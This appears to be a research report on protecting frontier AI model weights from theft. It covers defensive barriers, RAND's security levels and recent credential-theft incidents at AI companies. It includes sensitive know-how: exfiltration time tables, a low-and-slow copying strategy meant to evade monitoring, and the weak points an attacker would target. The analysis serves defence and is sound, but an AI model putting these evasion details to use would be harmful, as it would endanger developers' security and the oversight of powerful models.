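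The lack of public reports is therefore fairly good evidence that criminals are not trading the weights of leading models, but poor evidence about whether governments have them. This evidence is weakest for recent months, because companies take time to discover and report intrusions.

### What stands between a developer's account and the weights

A thief can't reach the weights with a customer's API key. Credentials stolen from an employee of the AI company may give access to source code, internal messages and build systems, and some employees also need to work with the weights. Companies can put four kinds of barrier between stolen credentials and the weights.

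Separated networks keep the servers that hold weights away from the laptops and office systems where people read email and install extensions, so a thief with a stolen Slack session can't connect to those servers. The separation can't be complete, because engineers have to reach the servers and new code has to get onto them. A thief who could change that code might get it to read the weights from inside the protected network. OpenAI restricted its code-deployment processes in May, which makes sense as a way to close this route while it investigated.

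If two people must approve a request, a thief who has stolen one person's account would still need to steal a second account or deceive a second employee. The rule works well for a deliberate request to copy a file, but less well for software that arrives as part of a normal change. The TanStack maintainer who accepted an unrelated change unknowingly set off the malicious release, and a second reviewer of that change would probably have seen nothing wrong either.

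Hardware protection keeps the weights encrypted in storage and in memory. A special processor decrypts them only after checking that the server is running approved software. Someone who copies the files from a disk or controls the rest of the server gets data that can't be used without the key. The protection depends on the processor having no serious flaws and on the approved software being sound, since that software works with the decrypted weights.

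Limits on outgoing data help protect model weights because the weights are large. The largest models take up a terabyte or more, whereas a stolen password is a few dozen characters long and can be sent out instantly.

These barriers protect the weights less if one account can get past several of them. Suppose an intruder has a one in ten chance of getting past each of three barriers. If the barriers are independent, the chance of getting past all three is one in a thousand. If the same administrator can open the network, grant the approval and raise the data limit, stealing that administrator's account is enough, and the chance is closer to one in ten. These odds are invented, but the point about independence holds for any odds. In the Cursor attack, each stolen credential led to another.

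### How long it takes to copy a model

Copying a terabyte at 10 megabytes a second takes about 28 hours. The table gives the times at other speeds, along with the time for a compressed copy that stores each number in a quarter of the space.

| Limit on outgoing data | 1 terabyte | Compressed to 250 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte a second | 17 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 100 megabytes a second | 2.8 hours | 42 minutes |
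| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours | 7 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 2.9 days |

Compressing the weights makes the model slightly worse, and the thief would have to do it inside the protected network, which gives the company another chance to notice the theft.

Low limits on outgoing data are practical because a model's normal output is small. A token of English text takes about four bytes, so servers producing a million tokens a second would send out roughly 4 megabytes a second. Under a limit of 10 megabytes a second, a thief could use the remaining 6 to copy about a terabyte of weights in 46 hours. That would more than double the usual traffic, which a simple alarm should catch.

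A patient thief could add only 10% to normal traffic, or 0.4 megabytes a second, and copy the weights in about 29 days. Monitoring would be much less likely to detect such a small increase. The limit gives the company time, but someone still has to discover the intrusion before the copy is finished. If Anthropic did shut Cathedral out on the day its monitoring raised the alarm, it would have acted soon enough to interrupt a 28-hour copy. The fake JetBrains plugins, by contrast, went unnoticed for more than seven months.

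The limit also has to cover every copy of the weights. If researchers keep a second copy on a server with a faster connection, or share one with a hosting company, a thief can steal that copy instead.

### RAND's security levels

The best-known framework for judging these defences comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024) set it out in a report called *Securing AI Model Weights*. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says that it identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could manage each one. The report then defines five security levels (SL) by the attackers that a company's defences could probably stop:

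| Level | Attackers the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organized cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

The packages that reached OpenAI went to anyone who installed them, so a company aiming for SL2 or above should be able to withstand attacks like these. The attack doesn't mean that OpenAI's weights fall short of SL2, because the levels describe the protection around the weights. A company can lose credentials from a laptop while other barriers still protect its weights.

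Outsiders can't easily check which security level a company has reached. In *Security*, a talk about datacenters and weights on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of SL4. The speaker said this was a personal estimate that the companies had not stated publicly. If the estimate is right, a government that made stealing the weights a priority would probably succeed.

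The companies themselves have committed to less than SL5. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on how fast data could leave. Its policy at the time covered theft by criminals, most insiders and states using broad, untargeted methods, but not by state programmes aimed specifically at Anthropic.

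In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a standard for the top security level. They argue that AI datacenters need their own security standards, which companies can update and that slow researchers down no more than necessary. The strictest barriers are a daily nuisance to the people who train and test models, which gives a company in a close race an incentive to postpone them.

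RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), covers the methods and design knowledge that make models better, rather than the weights. It lists 44 ways to steal these insights and proposes five security levels to match. A company can keep its weights on a few secured servers, but RAND points out that insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that a conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give one away.

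Credential theft threatens this knowledge more directly than it threatens weights. The malware in the TanStack attack got into OpenAI's source code repositories, although it took only credentials. Cathedral says its agents reached meeting transcripts and messages about advanced models. Yildirim mentions a so-called ethical hack that exposed the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, who may well discuss their work there.

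Yildirim reports that officials in Washington worry most about this kind of loss, because rivals could use Anthropic's trade secrets to reproduce its models. Trade secrets can also be stolen in person. US authorities accuse a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in a restricted conference room, and the FBI is investigating whether the engineer meant to pass information to the Saudi government. Ifeng reported in November 2026 that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

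### Whether these incidents are a warning

Some facts suggest that the incidents reveal little about the security of model weights. The malware in the TanStack attack collected whatever credentials it could find, and nothing in OpenAI's notices on either attack suggests that the attackers were looking for models. As far as OpenAI could tell, the attackers gained no further access with the credentials stolen in the TanStack attack. Cathedral's agents reached business systems after its direct attempts had failed, which is roughly what separated networks are supposed to achieve.

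Stealing weights is also often impractical or unnecessary. Running the largest models takes expensive hardware, and many buyers of stolen AI access want only cheap answers, which a stolen key already gives them. A rival developer can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers through relays, without breaking into anything.

Those facts mostly concern what the attackers wanted. An attacker who wanted weights could start from the same two laptops, then study what the employees had access to and wait, instead of taking a batch of credentials and moving on. Malicious code ran inside OpenAI twice in six weeks, though as far as the notices show, neither attack singled out the company. If Google's attribution is right, a state-backed group was behind the first attack. North Korean hackers are best known for stealing money, but a group that wanted something else from OpenAI could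 have used the same method.

The incidents also don't show that the barriers around the weights work, because nobody is known to have tested them in these attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic can say that intruders did not reach the weights, but if those intruders never tried, that is little evidence that the barriers would stop someone who did.

The incidents are therefore strong evidence that an outsider can get a first foothold in a leading AI company with few resources, but they reveal little about what the attacker could do next. Efforts to keep malware off every developer's machine will probably fail at some point, so it would be safer for a company to plan its defences as if an attacker already controls one and ask what that attacker could reach. The weak points are then the systems that deploy code to the protected servers, the administrators who can lift several limits at once, and the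 suppliers and research teams that keep their own copies of the weights.

A company could measure much of this by giving outside testers an ordinary developer's laptop and login, with weights as the target. It could publish how far they got and how long the company took to notice them, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Cathedral's testers got in through office software, so their results don't show how far someone with a developer's laptop and login would get at Anthropic.
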